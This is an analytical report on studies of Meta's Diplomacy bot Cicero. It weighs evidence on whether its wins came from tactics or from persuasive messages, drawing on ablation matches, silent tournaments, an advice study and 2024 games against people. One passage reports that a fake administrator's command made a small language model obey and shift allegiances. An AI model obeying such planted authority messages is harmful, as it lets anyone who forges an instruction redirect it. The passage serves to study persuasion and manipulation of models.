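| Against six imitation agents | With messages | Sending none | Gain from sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 13.7% | 18.3 points |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 1.1% | 13.2 points |
| Gain from planning | 17.7 points | 12.6 points | |

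Sending messages and planning well raised a bot's score by almost the same amount. Each helped more when combined with the other, because a player can do more with the support it has arranged if it chooses its own attacks well. Diplodocus-High had reached expert level in silent games, but here it scored lower than an ordinary imitation agent that could talk.

In the same matches, Bakhtin and colleagues plotted each bot's score against the number of messages it sent and found an almost perfect correlation. They could see no effect of what the messages said. This does not look much like negotiation, even though the figures above, taken alone, might suggest that about half of Cicero's success came from it.

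Cicero's score rose from 32.0% to 35.5% when the researchers removed the intents and switched off the filters. Without intents, its messages fitted its plans less well, and without filters, more nonsense got through. If content mattered, these changes should have hurt its score. The rise may be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. The researchers attribute the rise to the bot sending more messages without filters.

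Sending more messages had a much larger effect. In these matches, the standard version of Cicero waited before writing for as long as its timing model predicted a person would. In the league, it shortened the wait to 15 seconds for any message due to go out that turn. Using the shorter wait in these matches, Cicero sent about four times as many messages and scored 50.4%. Removing the intents as well raised the score to 52.0%.

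The imitation agents learned this weakness from human games. Players who cooperate write to each other often and warmly, so a long, friendly conversation is a good sign that they will not attack each other. An imitation agent learns to predict peace after such a conversation. Because it also chooses its own orders by prediction, it keeps the peace even if the other bot has sent only pleasantries. The same flaw allowed a false "thank you" to change the imitation model's prediction about England's army.

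Cicero persuaded these bots in the literal sense that its messages changed their moves, but it did not have to propose a good plan or tell a convincing lie to do so. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that matches against imitation agents may be an unreliable way to judge changes to a bot's dialogue.

People may also respond to friendly attention, but the human games cannot show how much, since frequent messages might help create alliances or result from them. An imitation agent reacts the same way in either case, so these matches neither establish nor rule out that sheer volume would have worked on the people in the league.

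### Messages between Ciceros

Extra messages had much less effect against six Ciceros. Sending four times as many raised Cicero's score from 14.3% to 15.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the imitation agent's from 4.5% to 4.8%. Unlike an imitation agent, a Cicero gives less weight to friendly messages from a neighbor who would gain by attacking.

Intents made no difference here either, as the version without them scored 14.5%. If Cicero had regularly used requests to persuade other Ciceros to make moves that favored it, a version that could not plan its requests should have done worse. The margin of 1.1 points is consistent with a small effect but rules out a large one.

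A Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six that did both, about a quarter less than an equal share. This is the closest either experiment comes to measuring how much silence hurts a Cicero playing against other Ciceros. A Cicero with the weaker value function scored even lower, at 8.2%, but the gap between the two scores is too small to be certain which change hurt more.

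Lost persuasion cannot explain all of those 3.8 lost points, because this Cicero also had to predict its neighbors' orders without reading their messages. Testing a version that could read but not write against six Ciceros would have separated the two effects, but the researchers tested that version against imitation agents instead. There, Cicero lost 18.3 points when it stopped writing and another 2.9 when it also stopped reading. Friendly messages influence Ciceros much less than they influence imitation agents, so reading could account for a larger share of the loss among Ciceros.

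### Three talking Ciceros and four silent ones

For the 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which all seven players were Ciceros. In each game they picked three at random to communicate and made the other four play silently. The three talkers always had the same kind of communication, and each kind appeared in 60 games:

- **Full language:** the talkers wrote to each other as Cicero normally does.
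- **Move information only:** a message went through only if it was about actions in the game. To identify these messages, the researchers used a program that turns English sentences into a formal notation of who does what, called abstract meaning representation.
- **Random messages:** the talkers sent old messages from earlier Diplomacy games. The researchers matched these to the sender's power, the recipient's power and the year, so they looked like Diplomacy talk but usually had nothing to do with the position on the board.

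Each game ran for 14 turns of movement, to the end of 1907, with ten minutes of communication per turn. The researchers then used a linear regression to estimate how a player's final number of supply centers depended on its power and on the kind of messages it could send. In symbols, the model is

$$c = \alpha + \beta_{\text{power}} + \gamma_{\text{messages}} + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is the final number of centers and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Russia, the middling power, and random messages are the baselines, so $\beta$ is zero for Russia, $\gamma$ is zero for random messages, and $\alpha$ is the expected result for a Russia that sends random messages. Every other $\beta$ or $\gamma$ is a number of centers gained or lost compared with that baseline.

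Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). Sending only move information, the most effective kind of communication, added 0.2 centers compared with random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). Full language did no better than a filtered version without the small talk, and neither differed significantly from random messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that the effect of playing France was 14 times as large as the effect of the best communication, and take this as support for their view that tactics drive Cicero's performance.

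### What the difference of 0.2 centers can support

The result is good evidence that the content of Cicero's messages gave it no large advantage among other Ciceros. It fits Meta's finding that removing the intents did not hurt its performance. It is weaker evidence that tactics explain Cicero's success, because all seven players used the same planning engine. The regression compares the effect of communication with the effect of the country a player drew, which involves neither talk nor skill. France has a favorable position and, as Richard Sharp wrote in a 1978 book on the game, is the easiest power to play. Drawing the best country could be worth 2.8 centers whether negotiation mattered a great deal or not at all. Meta's matches are better evidence for the importance of tactics because the researchers changed the planning and the score changed.

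The ratio of 14 is also unreliable because it comes from dividing by the estimated gain from communication, and the true gain might be zero. If the true gain were 0.9 centers, the top of its interval, the effect of playing France would be only about three times as large. A gain of 0.9 would add almost a fifth to the 4.9 centers that the average power holds when all 34 are taken. Judging by the width of the interval, an experiment of this size had about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one center, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a gain of half a center.

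Random messages are an awkward baseline for measuring the value of talk. They may keep some of the benefit of talking, because an old friendly message still registers as friendly in Cicero's imitation model, in which case the comparison understates the value of talk. They may also do harm by making a partner expect moves that nobody intends, in which case the comparison overstates it. Measuring the value of talk would require comparing the three talkers with the four silent players in the same games, but the 0.2 figure compares the talkers in some games with the talkers in others.

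Every game had both talkers and silent players, and the published comparison was with random messages. In news coverage, Lee instead reported that Cicero could send no messages in some games and only basic strategic information in others, and that its high score hardly changed. But Cicero could not have had a high average score in these games. All seven players were Ciceros sharing the same 34 centers, so their average was the same however well or badly they talked.

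The experiment can detect talk that helps the talkers as a group at the expense of the silent powers, but it also misses cases where one talker successfully manipulates another, because these leave the talkers' average number of centers unchanged. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example of how they recorded a game in which France, Germany and Turkey could talk and finished with 4, 10 and 9 centers, while the four silent powers finished with 11 between them. If Germany had gained one of its ten by talking France out of defending it, France would have lost a center and the talkers' average would have been the same.

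Each talker also had only two others to talk to, and the random draw did not guarantee that they were neighbors. England and Turkey, for example, start at opposite corners of the map and have little to offer each other in the early years. In a normal game, a player can look among six others for one whose interests fit its own. With only two possible partners, Cicero had fewer chances to gain centers through good communication, which would have pushed the estimate toward zero.

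### Why silence cost so much in one experiment

Meta's largest effect, the fall from 32.0% to 13.7%, came from games against imitation agents. The 2024 study used no imitation agents. Its listeners were all Ciceros, and Meta had already found that Ciceros responded little to how much another player wrote or what its messages were meant to achieve. In games among Ciceros, communication appears to have had a small effect in both experiments.

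The results don't match exactly, since Meta's Cicero still lost about a quarter of its score when it could neither send nor read messages. But that Cicero was the only silent player, facing six who were all coordinating with each other, whereas most players in the 2024 games were silent. It was also compared with a Cicero that communicated normally, not one that sent random messages. A modest loss under those conditions is compatible with an interval that reaches 0.9 centers.

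Neither kind of opponent is a good substitute for a person. Imitation agents are too easily won over by attention. Copies of Cicero are probably too hard to win over, because their value function doesn't count the goodwill that good human negotiators try to build. If Cicero has little success persuading copies of itself, the reason could be that it argues badly or that it is hard to persuade.

With the faster messaging it used in the league, Cicero scored 50.4% against imitation agents and 15.7% against other Ciceros. Against people it scored 25.8%. These results suggest that people may differ a lot from both kinds of bot as opponents, so a score against one group is a poor guide to a score against another. Because the three groups also differed in tactical skill, the scores don't show how gullible each one was.

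### Other cases where the opponents decided the result

The same problem occurs in Diplomacy played without talk. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), by four of Cicero's developers, describes DORA, a bot that learned entirely by playing against itself. A single bot based on human data lost by a wide margin against a group of DORAs, but a single DORA did no better than average against a group of bots based on human data. Each kind of bot had learned to play well among its own kind. Bakhtin and colleagues later reported that a bot that had learned as DORA did was superhuman in the two-player version of the game but did poorly with several human players, because it did not behave as potential human allies expected.

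Cicero's value function also did better than an alternative against some opponents and worse against others, even in a purely tactical comparison. Bakhtin and colleagues found that it scored 55% against six bots that coordinated their orders, compared with 47% for a value function trained with the method behind Diplodocus. Against a population of bots that each planned independently, Cicero's scored 22% and the other 26%.

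Bots can benefit from communicating with each other if they are built to make use of it. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave Diplomacy bots a way to agree on contracts about joint plans, and these bots outperformed bots that could not make agreements. Bots that broke their contracts could exploit the others, but their advantage shrank sharply when the others punished them. The small effect in the 2024 games therefore reflects Cicero's design more than a general feature of play between bots. Cicero's messages are loosely tied to its planning, and it has no comparable way to hold a partner to an agreement.

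Talk may even narrow a strong player's lead. *Democratizing Diplomacy* tested two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model. Each game's score depended on how long France survived and how many centers it held, with a bonus for an early win. In silent games, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With negotiation, its lead was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it less likely to take their territory. Twenty games are too few to be confident that talk changed the gap, but the result suggests that removing messages doesn't necessarily hurt the better player.

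The same researchers also tested what would win over a small model, Mistral-Small. They made every other power regard Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to improve those relations by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey succeeded about as often as the best of the ordinary methods and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. A human player would probably dismiss such a message. A score for persuasion against bots may therefore be higher or lower than it would be against people, because bots can be more gullible than people or less responsive to messages.

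Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to follow their 180 games with five to ten against people, using a Cicero that could send only information about moves. Those games would test the effect of Cicero's talk on people, as the question requires, but so few could reveal only a large drop in its win rate.

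## Similar moves without Cicero's words: silent games and advice to players

In 2022 Meta also tested Diplodocus, a bot that plans much like Cicero, against people in silent Diplomacy. Both bots use piKL to predict people's orders and then look for a strong reply. Two years later, six researchers from the 2024 study separated Cicero's moves from its words in another way. They showed human players what Cicero would have done in their place.

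### A tournament without messages

In their paper on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues describe a tournament of 200 games, each with one bot and six people. The 62 people ranged from beginners to experts and came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. Four bots played 50 games each:

- **Diplodocus-High** and **Diplodocus-Low** learned by playing against themselves while keeping fairly close to human habits. Diplodocus-High kept closer.
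- **BRBot** learned to beat opponents who did exactly what an imitation model predicted.
- **DORA** learned without any human games.

In some ways the conditions were harder than in Cicero's league. The players knew that one of the seven was a bot, though not which one. Some people in Meta's earlier silent games had tried to identify the bot, but they often couldn't tell it from the human players, according to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues. The tournament also had no fixed final turn. Each year from 1909 to 1912 began with a 20% chance that the game would stop, and each later year with a 40% chance, so nobody could safely save a betrayal for the last move. The contractor running the games ended many of the first 80 or so too early. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid people by the hour rather than by result, which may have made some of them try less hard.

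The ranks in this table are among the 43 participants, including bots, who played at least five games. They come from a rating that adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents and the countries the player was assigned. The margins are one standard error.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
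| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Person with the most games of those ranked in the top eight | 5 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Together, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged about 26.5% over 100 games. That is roughly four standard errors above an equal share of 14.3%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. Two people had higher averages, although they played only three games between them.

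Diplodocus-High's 27% is close to the 25.8% that Cicero averaged in the league. A player that plans this way can therefore gain a lead about as large as Cicero's without sending any messages, so Cicero need not have been unusually persuasive to get its results.

The difference between the two bots' scores doesn't measure the value of talk, though, because the two events had different players, endings and rules about disclosing the bot. People in the silent games also couldn't talk to each other. In the league they could, and they coordinated their support orders more often than Cicero did. A silent bot there would have been the only player left out of every agreement. The silent tournament's results are consistent with Cicero's messages having added little to its tactical lead, but also with the messages having protected that lead by letting Cicero take part in the bargaining.

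Limited evidence suggests that Diplodocus would have struggled among players who talk. Diplodocus-High scored below an equal share against Meta's talking imitation agents, although friendly chatter worked unusually well on those agents. An expert who reviewed its tournament games thought it put little effort into cooperating. The expert wrote that many great players of silent Diplomacy do the same, "but it will not hold up in press games" (games with messages).

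### Influencing people through moves

Calculation alone doesn't win silent games against people. DORA also looked ahead before choosing its orders, but it did no better than an equal share. One of the experts noticed that when it played Turkey, it seemed to keep playing as if Russia would not attack. Diplodocus was strong partly because it had a good model of what people would do, and Cicero had one as well.

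Diplodocus also changed what people did. Markus Zijlstra, the expert who recalled it winning his trust with support orders and then attacking him, gives another example in Dharna and colleagues. Germany normally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets in the early game and sent them toward Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France leaving Germany's weak western border alone. According to Zijlstra, most French players did, because a Germany with so many fleets didn't look like a threat to them. A person negotiating as Germany might have spent several messages trying to get the same result.

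These choices were tactics, but they influenced other players much as a message would. A bot that can influence players this way loses less by being silent than one that can only calculate attacks.

Diplodocus also had habits that had less to do with signals. It often gave up areas that people would consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to hold. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when under attack, and found that this helped him keep pace with the bot for a long time in one tournament. He suspects that using its full German opening would raise his average, but he still avoids it because he dislikes the risk of ruining a game in which he would otherwise have done well.

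Zijlstra's stories are the recollections of one player, and he worked on Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues ran a more systematic review. They showed three experts seven games by each of the four bots, one game as each power, without revealing which bot was which. All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest bot and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about its signals. One praised Diplodocus-Low for using its builds and supports to show whom it wanted as an ally. Another called many of its supports meaningless and its play "very weak". Each expert saw different games, so both could be right about the games they saw. The tournament scores are stronger evidence of how well Diplodocus played than these reviews are of how it won people over.

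### Cicero as an adviser

In silent games, no player can send messages. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) let players talk and varied the help that people received. They turned Cicero into an adviser named Pholus.

Pholus follows the game from the player's position and reads the player's messages. It works out what Cicero would do there, but shows the result to the player instead of acting on it. Each time the player sends a message, it calculates its advice again. On every turn, the researchers randomly gave each person one of four settings:

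- no advice
- message advice, which suggests whom to write to and what to write
- move advice, which suggests orders for the player's units
- both kinds of advice

The study covered twelve games with 41 human players, 1,070 player turns and 117 hours of play. Some players were veterans, and others were novices who had never played and didn't know the rules. Each game had two to five people, and copies of Cicero played the other powers. Turns lasted ten minutes and games about three hours. Each player received a $70 gift card per game and up to $29 more for doing well.

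The settings changed at random from turn to turn, so a difference between them should not simply reflect better players asking for more help. This makes the study the most direct comparison of Cicero's moves with its messages in games that include people.

### Which advice people followed

| Players | Move advice offered | Accepted | Message advice offered | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
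| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

Novices accepted move advice about five times as often as message advice, and veterans about twice as often. Both groups apparently found Cicero's moves more useful than its words. Move advice may also have been easier to accept, because a player can copy orders unchanged but has to fit a message into a conversation they have been having in their own style. Veterans may have rejected move advice because they didn't need it. In a survey after the games, they said it often matched what they had already planned.

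Acceptance also doesn't count advice that players used without copying it. Pholus once suggested the message "bounce in Galicia again?", a proposal that two players both move there so that neither gets in. The player sent the same question in slightly different words. Gu and colleagues looked for such cases by scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, and this pair scored 0.74. Many pairs scored high, so they concluded that players often sent minor variations on the advice.

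However, the score is a poor measure of the advice's influence. In another case, Pholus suggested warning Turkey that Russia was about to attack, and the player instead told Turkey about a plan to hold Marseilles. These messages have almost nothing in common, yet they scored 0.55, nearly as high as a pair in which both messages reassured Russia about an English army. Even a close match doesn't prove the advice had any effect, since two players looking at the same board will often want to ask the same thing.

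The novices' orders offer a glimpse of what conversation did to the advice. Gu and colleagues measured the overlap between a player's orders $x$ and the suggested orders $y$ as

$$A = \frac{|x \cap y|}{|x|}$$

so a player with five units who gave four of them the suggested orders would score 80%. Novices averaged 80% at the start of a turn, and their orders matched the advice completely 46% of the time. By the end of the turn, the overlap had fallen by 10% and complete matches by 8%. The researchers take this as a sign that novices didn't follow the advice blindly. It is also what would happen if other players talked them into something else, but the figures can't show how often that was the reason.

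### Whether the advice helped

To estimate the effect of each setting, Gu and colleagues used a linear regression to predict how many supply centers a player gained or lost in a turn. The model they describe resembles the one for the 180 games between Ciceros:

$$\Delta c = \alpha + \beta_{\text{power}} + \gamma_{\text{advice}} + \delta_{\text{experience}} + \theta t + \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta c$ is the change in centers and $t$ is the number of turns played so far. They also used a standard penalty on large coefficients, which pulls all the estimates toward zero.

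The coefficient for no advice was about −0.05 centers per turn. It was slightly positive for move advice and highest for both kinds together. Message advice alone had a negative coefficient, so people appeared to do worse when Pholus advised them only on messages. In an earlier version of the paper, Gu and colleagues described message advice alone as no different from no advice, though possibly harmful.

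If these estimates are right, Cicero's moves helped people more than its messages did, and its messages helped only alongside its moves. That would make sense, because a request for support is more useful to a player who has a good attack to support. But the researchers give no margins of error for these effects, and the margins must be large. With 1,070 turns split four ways, each setting has about 270. If the change in a player's centers has a standard deviation of one per turn (an assumed figure, not one from the study), the difference between any two settings would have a standard error of about 0.09, nearly twice the reported effect of −0.05. Detecting a true difference of 0.05 reliably would take more than 6,000 turns in each setting.

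The results for novices are uncertain for the same reason. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, although three or four of the seven players in a game usually are. The researchers conclude that advice brings novices up to the level of veterans. But the model above assumes that advice has the same effect on everyone, so it can't be used to test whether novices gained more. The study also adds little to the evidence that Cicero itself was stronger than people. Gu and colleagues write that it "dominates" because it won eight of the twelve games, but copies of Cicero held about half the places. If they were no better than the other players, they would still win eight or more games about one time in five.

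### Why the comparison is hard on messages

Even with many more games, this design would probably understate what Cicero's messages can do, because the regression measures the effect of offering advice, whether or not players accept it. People accepted fewer than 200 of the roughly 4,300 suggested messages, so even an excellent message would rarely have had a chance to affect the game.

The researchers also counted only the centers that changed hands in the same turn. A good attack usually gains centers at once, but a message that starts an alliance may lead to gains a year later, when the player has a different setting or no advice. About half of the players a person could message were also Ciceros, which had barely responded to the content of messages in the matches between bots.

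The study also had no setting without talk. People who received no message advice still wrote their own messages, so the study compares Cicero's suggestions with what people would have written anyway. A small or negative effect would mean that Cicero negotiated no better than the person it was advising. Its messages could still be much better than silence, and that is the comparison needed to judge whether Cicero needed to talk in the league.

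In one game, a player made better use of words than Pholus did. Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia, which had stronger forces nearby and was likely to take it back. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested replies that deflected the blame, including "I thought you were lying". Italy's player ignored them and instead asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw with a neighboring unit. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city.

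The researchers chose this example, so it can't show how often people did better than the advice. But players made a similar complaint in the survey. They found the suggested messages useful for quick, simple exchanges but less so for detailed plans, and said the advice often didn't fit their alliances. The move advice had the same weakness. Pholus sometimes recommended attacking a neighbor the player wanted to work with, which might gain a center that turn but lose an ally for the rest of the game.

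## The 24 games of 2024 against people who knew a bot was playing

Gu and colleagues based the format of their advice games on an earlier series in which Cicero played rather than advised. In that series, part of the 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues entered Cicero in 24 games against people who knew a bot was present, and had those people enter their planned orders before they talked. Meta's league records contain people's final orders but not what they had planned before a conversation. By comparing planned orders with final ones, the researchers could look for cases where talking had changed someone's mind.

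### The players and their extra tasks

Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the other powers. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Some people played more than once, so there were fewer than 69 different players. The researchers recruited them from Diplomacy forums, including Discord and Reddit, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. A game usually lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes allowed for each turn, twice the limit in the league.

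The researchers told everyone beforehand that a computer was taking part. They also changed the game's interface so that people could:

- enter the orders they were planning before any negotiation
- mark each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral
- mark each message they received as true or a lie
- guess whether each of the other powers was a person or a bot

The researchers logged the intents that Cicero's language model used to write its messages. They collected 1,328 sets of planned orders from people and 2,632 from Cicero.

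On average, a person sent 107 messages per game and received 134. With ten-minute turns, someone who labelled them all had to label one about every 35 seconds while also negotiating and studying the board, so some of the labels were probably hasty. The researchers suggest that 15-minute turns might improve the conversations, because inexperienced players may find the early turns overwhelming.

The games produced 27,665 messages, of which Cicero sent 20,270. Almost half of all the messages went from one Cicero to another. The averages below were calculated for this report by dividing the study's totals by the approximate number of opponents of each kind.

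| Sender and recipient | Messages per game to each such opponent |
|---|---|
| Person to person | about 16 |
| Person to Cicero | about 19 |
| Cicero to person | about 26 |
| Cicero to Cicero | about 41 |

People wrote at least as much to each copy of Cicero as to each human opponent. Knowing that a bot was playing did not stop them from negotiating with it, so Cicero had plenty of chances to persuade them.

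### From a message to an order

Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to find the moves that each message mentioned. The program translates English into abstract meaning representation (AMR), the notation they had used to filter messages in the 180 games between Ciceros. AMR breaks a sentence into simple linked facts, such as "there is a move", "the mover is Germany" and "the destination is Sweden", so two messages that propose the same move in different words should get much the same translation.

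The program learned from 8,878 utterances that annotators had translated by hand. These came from the University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* dataset, which contains 17,289 messages from 12 games. About half of the utterances, such as "Lemme think about your idea", mentioned no action and got an empty translation. Only 598 gave complete information. The other 3,868 left something out, such as where a unit was starting from or what a player was agreeing to. Players can omit these details because they all see the same map.

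The researchers tested the program on games that they had kept out of its training. If $P$ is the share of the program's facts that match the annotators' and $R$ is the share of the annotators' facts that the program found, its score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which is high only if both shares are high. On a scale from 0 to 100, the successive versions scored as follows:

| Version of the program | Score |
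|---|---|
| General-purpose translator | 22.8 |
| Trained on Diplomacy messages | 61.9 |
| Also given the sender and recipient | 64.6 |
| Sender and recipient encoded separately | 65.4 |
| Pronouns and some abbreviations replaced by full names | 66.6 |

The score of 66.6 measures how closely the facts in the translations matched those in the correct versions, not the share of translations that were entirely right. A translation with the correct player, unit and starting point but the wrong destination gets most of the facts right, but it is useless for checking whether someone kept a promise.

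In the paper's main example, England writes to Germany, "You can steal STP from Russia if you're in SWE next turn", and adds, "I will support you there." The process works roughly like this:

1. The program replaces "I" with England, "you" with Germany, "STP" with St. Petersburg and "SWE" with Sweden.
2. It translates the result into AMR, which should include England's offer to support a German move.
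3. The map supplies the missing details. England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea next to Sweden, so the German order would be "F SKA - SWE".
4. A detector looks for that order in Germany's earlier plan and in its final orders.

Even a person needs some judgment to read this message. "There" could mean St. Petersburg or Sweden, and a fleet in Norway can support a move into either. The researchers take it to mean Sweden. If Germany agrees to go there, the detector can reach several results:

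| Germany's plan before talking | Germany's final order | What the detector records |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the North Sea | Move to Sweden | England persuaded Germany |
| Move to Sweden | Move to Sweden | No persuasion, because Germany already planned the move |
| Move to the North Sea | Attack Norway | Germany broke a commitment |

A mistranslated message can make an honest player look dishonest. In one game, Turkey offered to cooperate if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The program translated this as a promise to move to Serbia, so the detector recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not go there. The program also sometimes adds a made-up move to short answers such as "Sure." The detector looks back only one message, so it misses many plans that players work out over a longer conversation.

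A later experiment gives some idea of how much translation errors matter. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used AMR in a lie detector and tested it on messages between people. The detector caught 24% of the lies, and 30% after the researchers corrected faulty translations by hand. Most of the lies it missed contained no proposal that AMR could capture, so perfect translation would not have helped it catch them.

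### Twenty wins out of 24

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, or 83% (the paper gives 84%). Since games usually stopped after 14 turns, a win presumably means finishing with the most supply centers, even if fewer than 18. Wongkamjan and colleagues say the result "strongly suggests that Cicero has super-human strategy". A summary on a University of Maryland project page also attributes the wins to "superhuman strategy, not superhuman communication".

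However, "Cicero won" means that any one of the copies in a game won, and there were usually about four. The study does not adjust for this, but the seat counts allow a rough calculation. If all the players had been equally good, Cicero's 99 of the 168 seats would have brought it about 14 wins. Treating every game as if it had the average number of Ciceros, the chance of 20 or more wins would be

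$$\sum_{w=20}^{24} \binom{24}{w}\, p^{w} (1-p)^{24-w} \approx 0.01, \qquad p = \frac{99}{168}$$

A 1% chance makes luck an unlikely explanation, so Cicero was very probably better than the people it played. But it won only about six more games than equally skilled players would have, a much smaller lead than 84% would mean if one bot had played six people. On average, each Cicero won 20% of its games and each person won 6%, compared with an equal share of 14%.

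By that measure, a Cicero was about three and a half times as likely to win as a person. Because there were so few games, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from roughly 1.2 to 14. It should probably be even wider, because some people played in several games.

The average number of centers at the end of the game also favored Cicero, whichever power it played:

| Power | Centers at the start | People's average at the end | Cicero's average at the end |
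|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 3 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 3 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 3 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 3 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 4 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 3 | 1.1 | 6.9 |

With each power weighted equally, Cicero averaged 6.0 centers and people averaged 3.3. The assignment of powers does not explain this lead. People played France, the strongest power, 14 times, compared with about ten times if the assignment had been even.

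The differences between powers are harder to interpret. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people kept up with Cicero when they played powers that need careful coordination, such as Italy with its mix of fleets and armies, and fell behind with powers that need less, such as Austria. But Turkey also needs both fleets and armies, and people did nearly as badly with Turkey as with Austria. Only five people played England, and about ten played each of the other powers except France, so a few early defeats could change these averages a lot.

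Each Cicero may have benefited from the presence of the others. Cicero predicts other players with its planning engine, and most of its opponents in these games were choosing their orders with the same engine. It may have predicted them better than it predicted people, while each person faced mostly opponents that did not play like people. DORA, Meta's bot that learned without human games, had a similar advantage when most of the players were copies of it, and lost that advantage when it was the only copy in the game. The league games avoid this problem because Cicero usually faced six people.

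Cicero's play could be called superhuman only if it had clearly beaten strong opponents. The paper mentions "top players" but does not break down the results by skill. Of the 25 people who rated their own ability in a survey, only about 8% disagreed that they were "really good at Diplomacy", which reflects their confidence more than their strength. The games support the narrower claim that Cicero was better than the average volunteer from the forums.

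Like the league scores, the wins alone do not show how much of Cicero's success came from tactics and how much from persuasion. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee that Cicero is good because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make". The study's evidence for this is that Cicero won games even though its attempts to persuade people succeeded about half as often as other people's attempts did.

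### How well people recognized the bot

The researchers used an F-score to measure how well people spotted Cicero. It has the same formula as the score for translations, but here $P$ is the share of a person's "bot" guesses that were right, and $R$ is the share of the bots that the person found. A perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of movement to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had met it before did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such bots may be present.

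These scores look less impressive next to what guessing would achieve. About two thirds of a person's opponents were Ciceros. Assuming the formula was applied in the usual way, with bots as the players to find, simple rules of thumb would have given these results:

| How a person guesses | Approximate F-score |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each opponent | 0.57 |
| Calls every opponent a bot | 0.78 to 0.81 |
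| Average person after the first turn | 0.58 |
| Average person at the end | 0.81 |

After one turn, people identified bots about as well as someone tossing a coin, and by the end they did about as well as someone who guessed that everybody was a bot. They may have learned to tell Cicero from a person, or only that there were many Ciceros in the game. The average values of $P$ and $R$ would show which, but the paper gives only the combined score. Returning players had an advantage either way, because they could remember how many bots there had been last time.

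In the survey, 12 of 42 respondents agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 14 disagreed. That fits with people having good suspicions about some players and being unsure about others. In the league, by contrast, nobody had voiced a suspicion during a game.

Message timing may have helped some people recognize Cicero. In Cunningham's *Game Night*, an article about the US military research program that funded the work, Jordan Boyd-Graber, another of the researchers, commented on Diplomacy bots in general. He said that people have norms about how long to wait for an answer and how many more messages to send in the meantime, and that computers do not follow them. Cicero has a model for imitating human timing, but it still sent almost twice as many messages per seat as people did.

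### Making plans with the bots

Survey respondents also rated statements about cooperation from 1 to 5. The table groups ratings of 1 and 2 as "disagree" and ratings of 4 and 5 as "agree". The counts are calculated from the published percentages of 42 responses.

| Statement | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was able to make plans with other players | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 22 | 8 | 12 |
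| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| Human players communicated transparently | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| AI players communicated transparently | 16 | 19 | 7 |

More than half of the respondents said they could not make plans with the AIs, but more than a quarter said they could. Only slightly more had managed to plan with "other players". A person usually had only about two human opponents, who might be on the far side of the map, so even a good negotiator could have had trouble finding a human ally. The clearer differences between bots and humans were in how transparent people found them and in how few people enjoyed talking to the bots.

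Meta had reported that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. That finding and the 2024 survey results can both be true. Players in the league judged Cicero as another person in a hurry, whereas those in 2024 knew a bot was playing and had twice as long to notice a message that made no sense. They also answered the questions about "the AIs" after the game, when a poor experience with one player could already have helped convince them that it was a bot. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the dislike came from Cicero's messages and how much from knowing, or suspecting, that a bot had written them.

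### The games with a restricted Cicero

None of the 24 games included a Cicero with less ability to talk. The researchers planned to test one in the five to ten further games, where it could send people only information about moves. They meant to keep everything else the same and see whether Cicero still won about as often.

The team does not appear to have published any results from the games that restricted how Cicero could talk. Gu and colleagues' advice games cannot stand in for them, because Cicero could talk normally in those games. The 2025 paper on lie detection by Wongkamjan and colleagues used existing games and collected no new data from people. Wongkamjan, the study's lead author, posted a publication list in 2025 that includes no paper on the restricted games. The University of Maryland page for the team's next project does not include one either.

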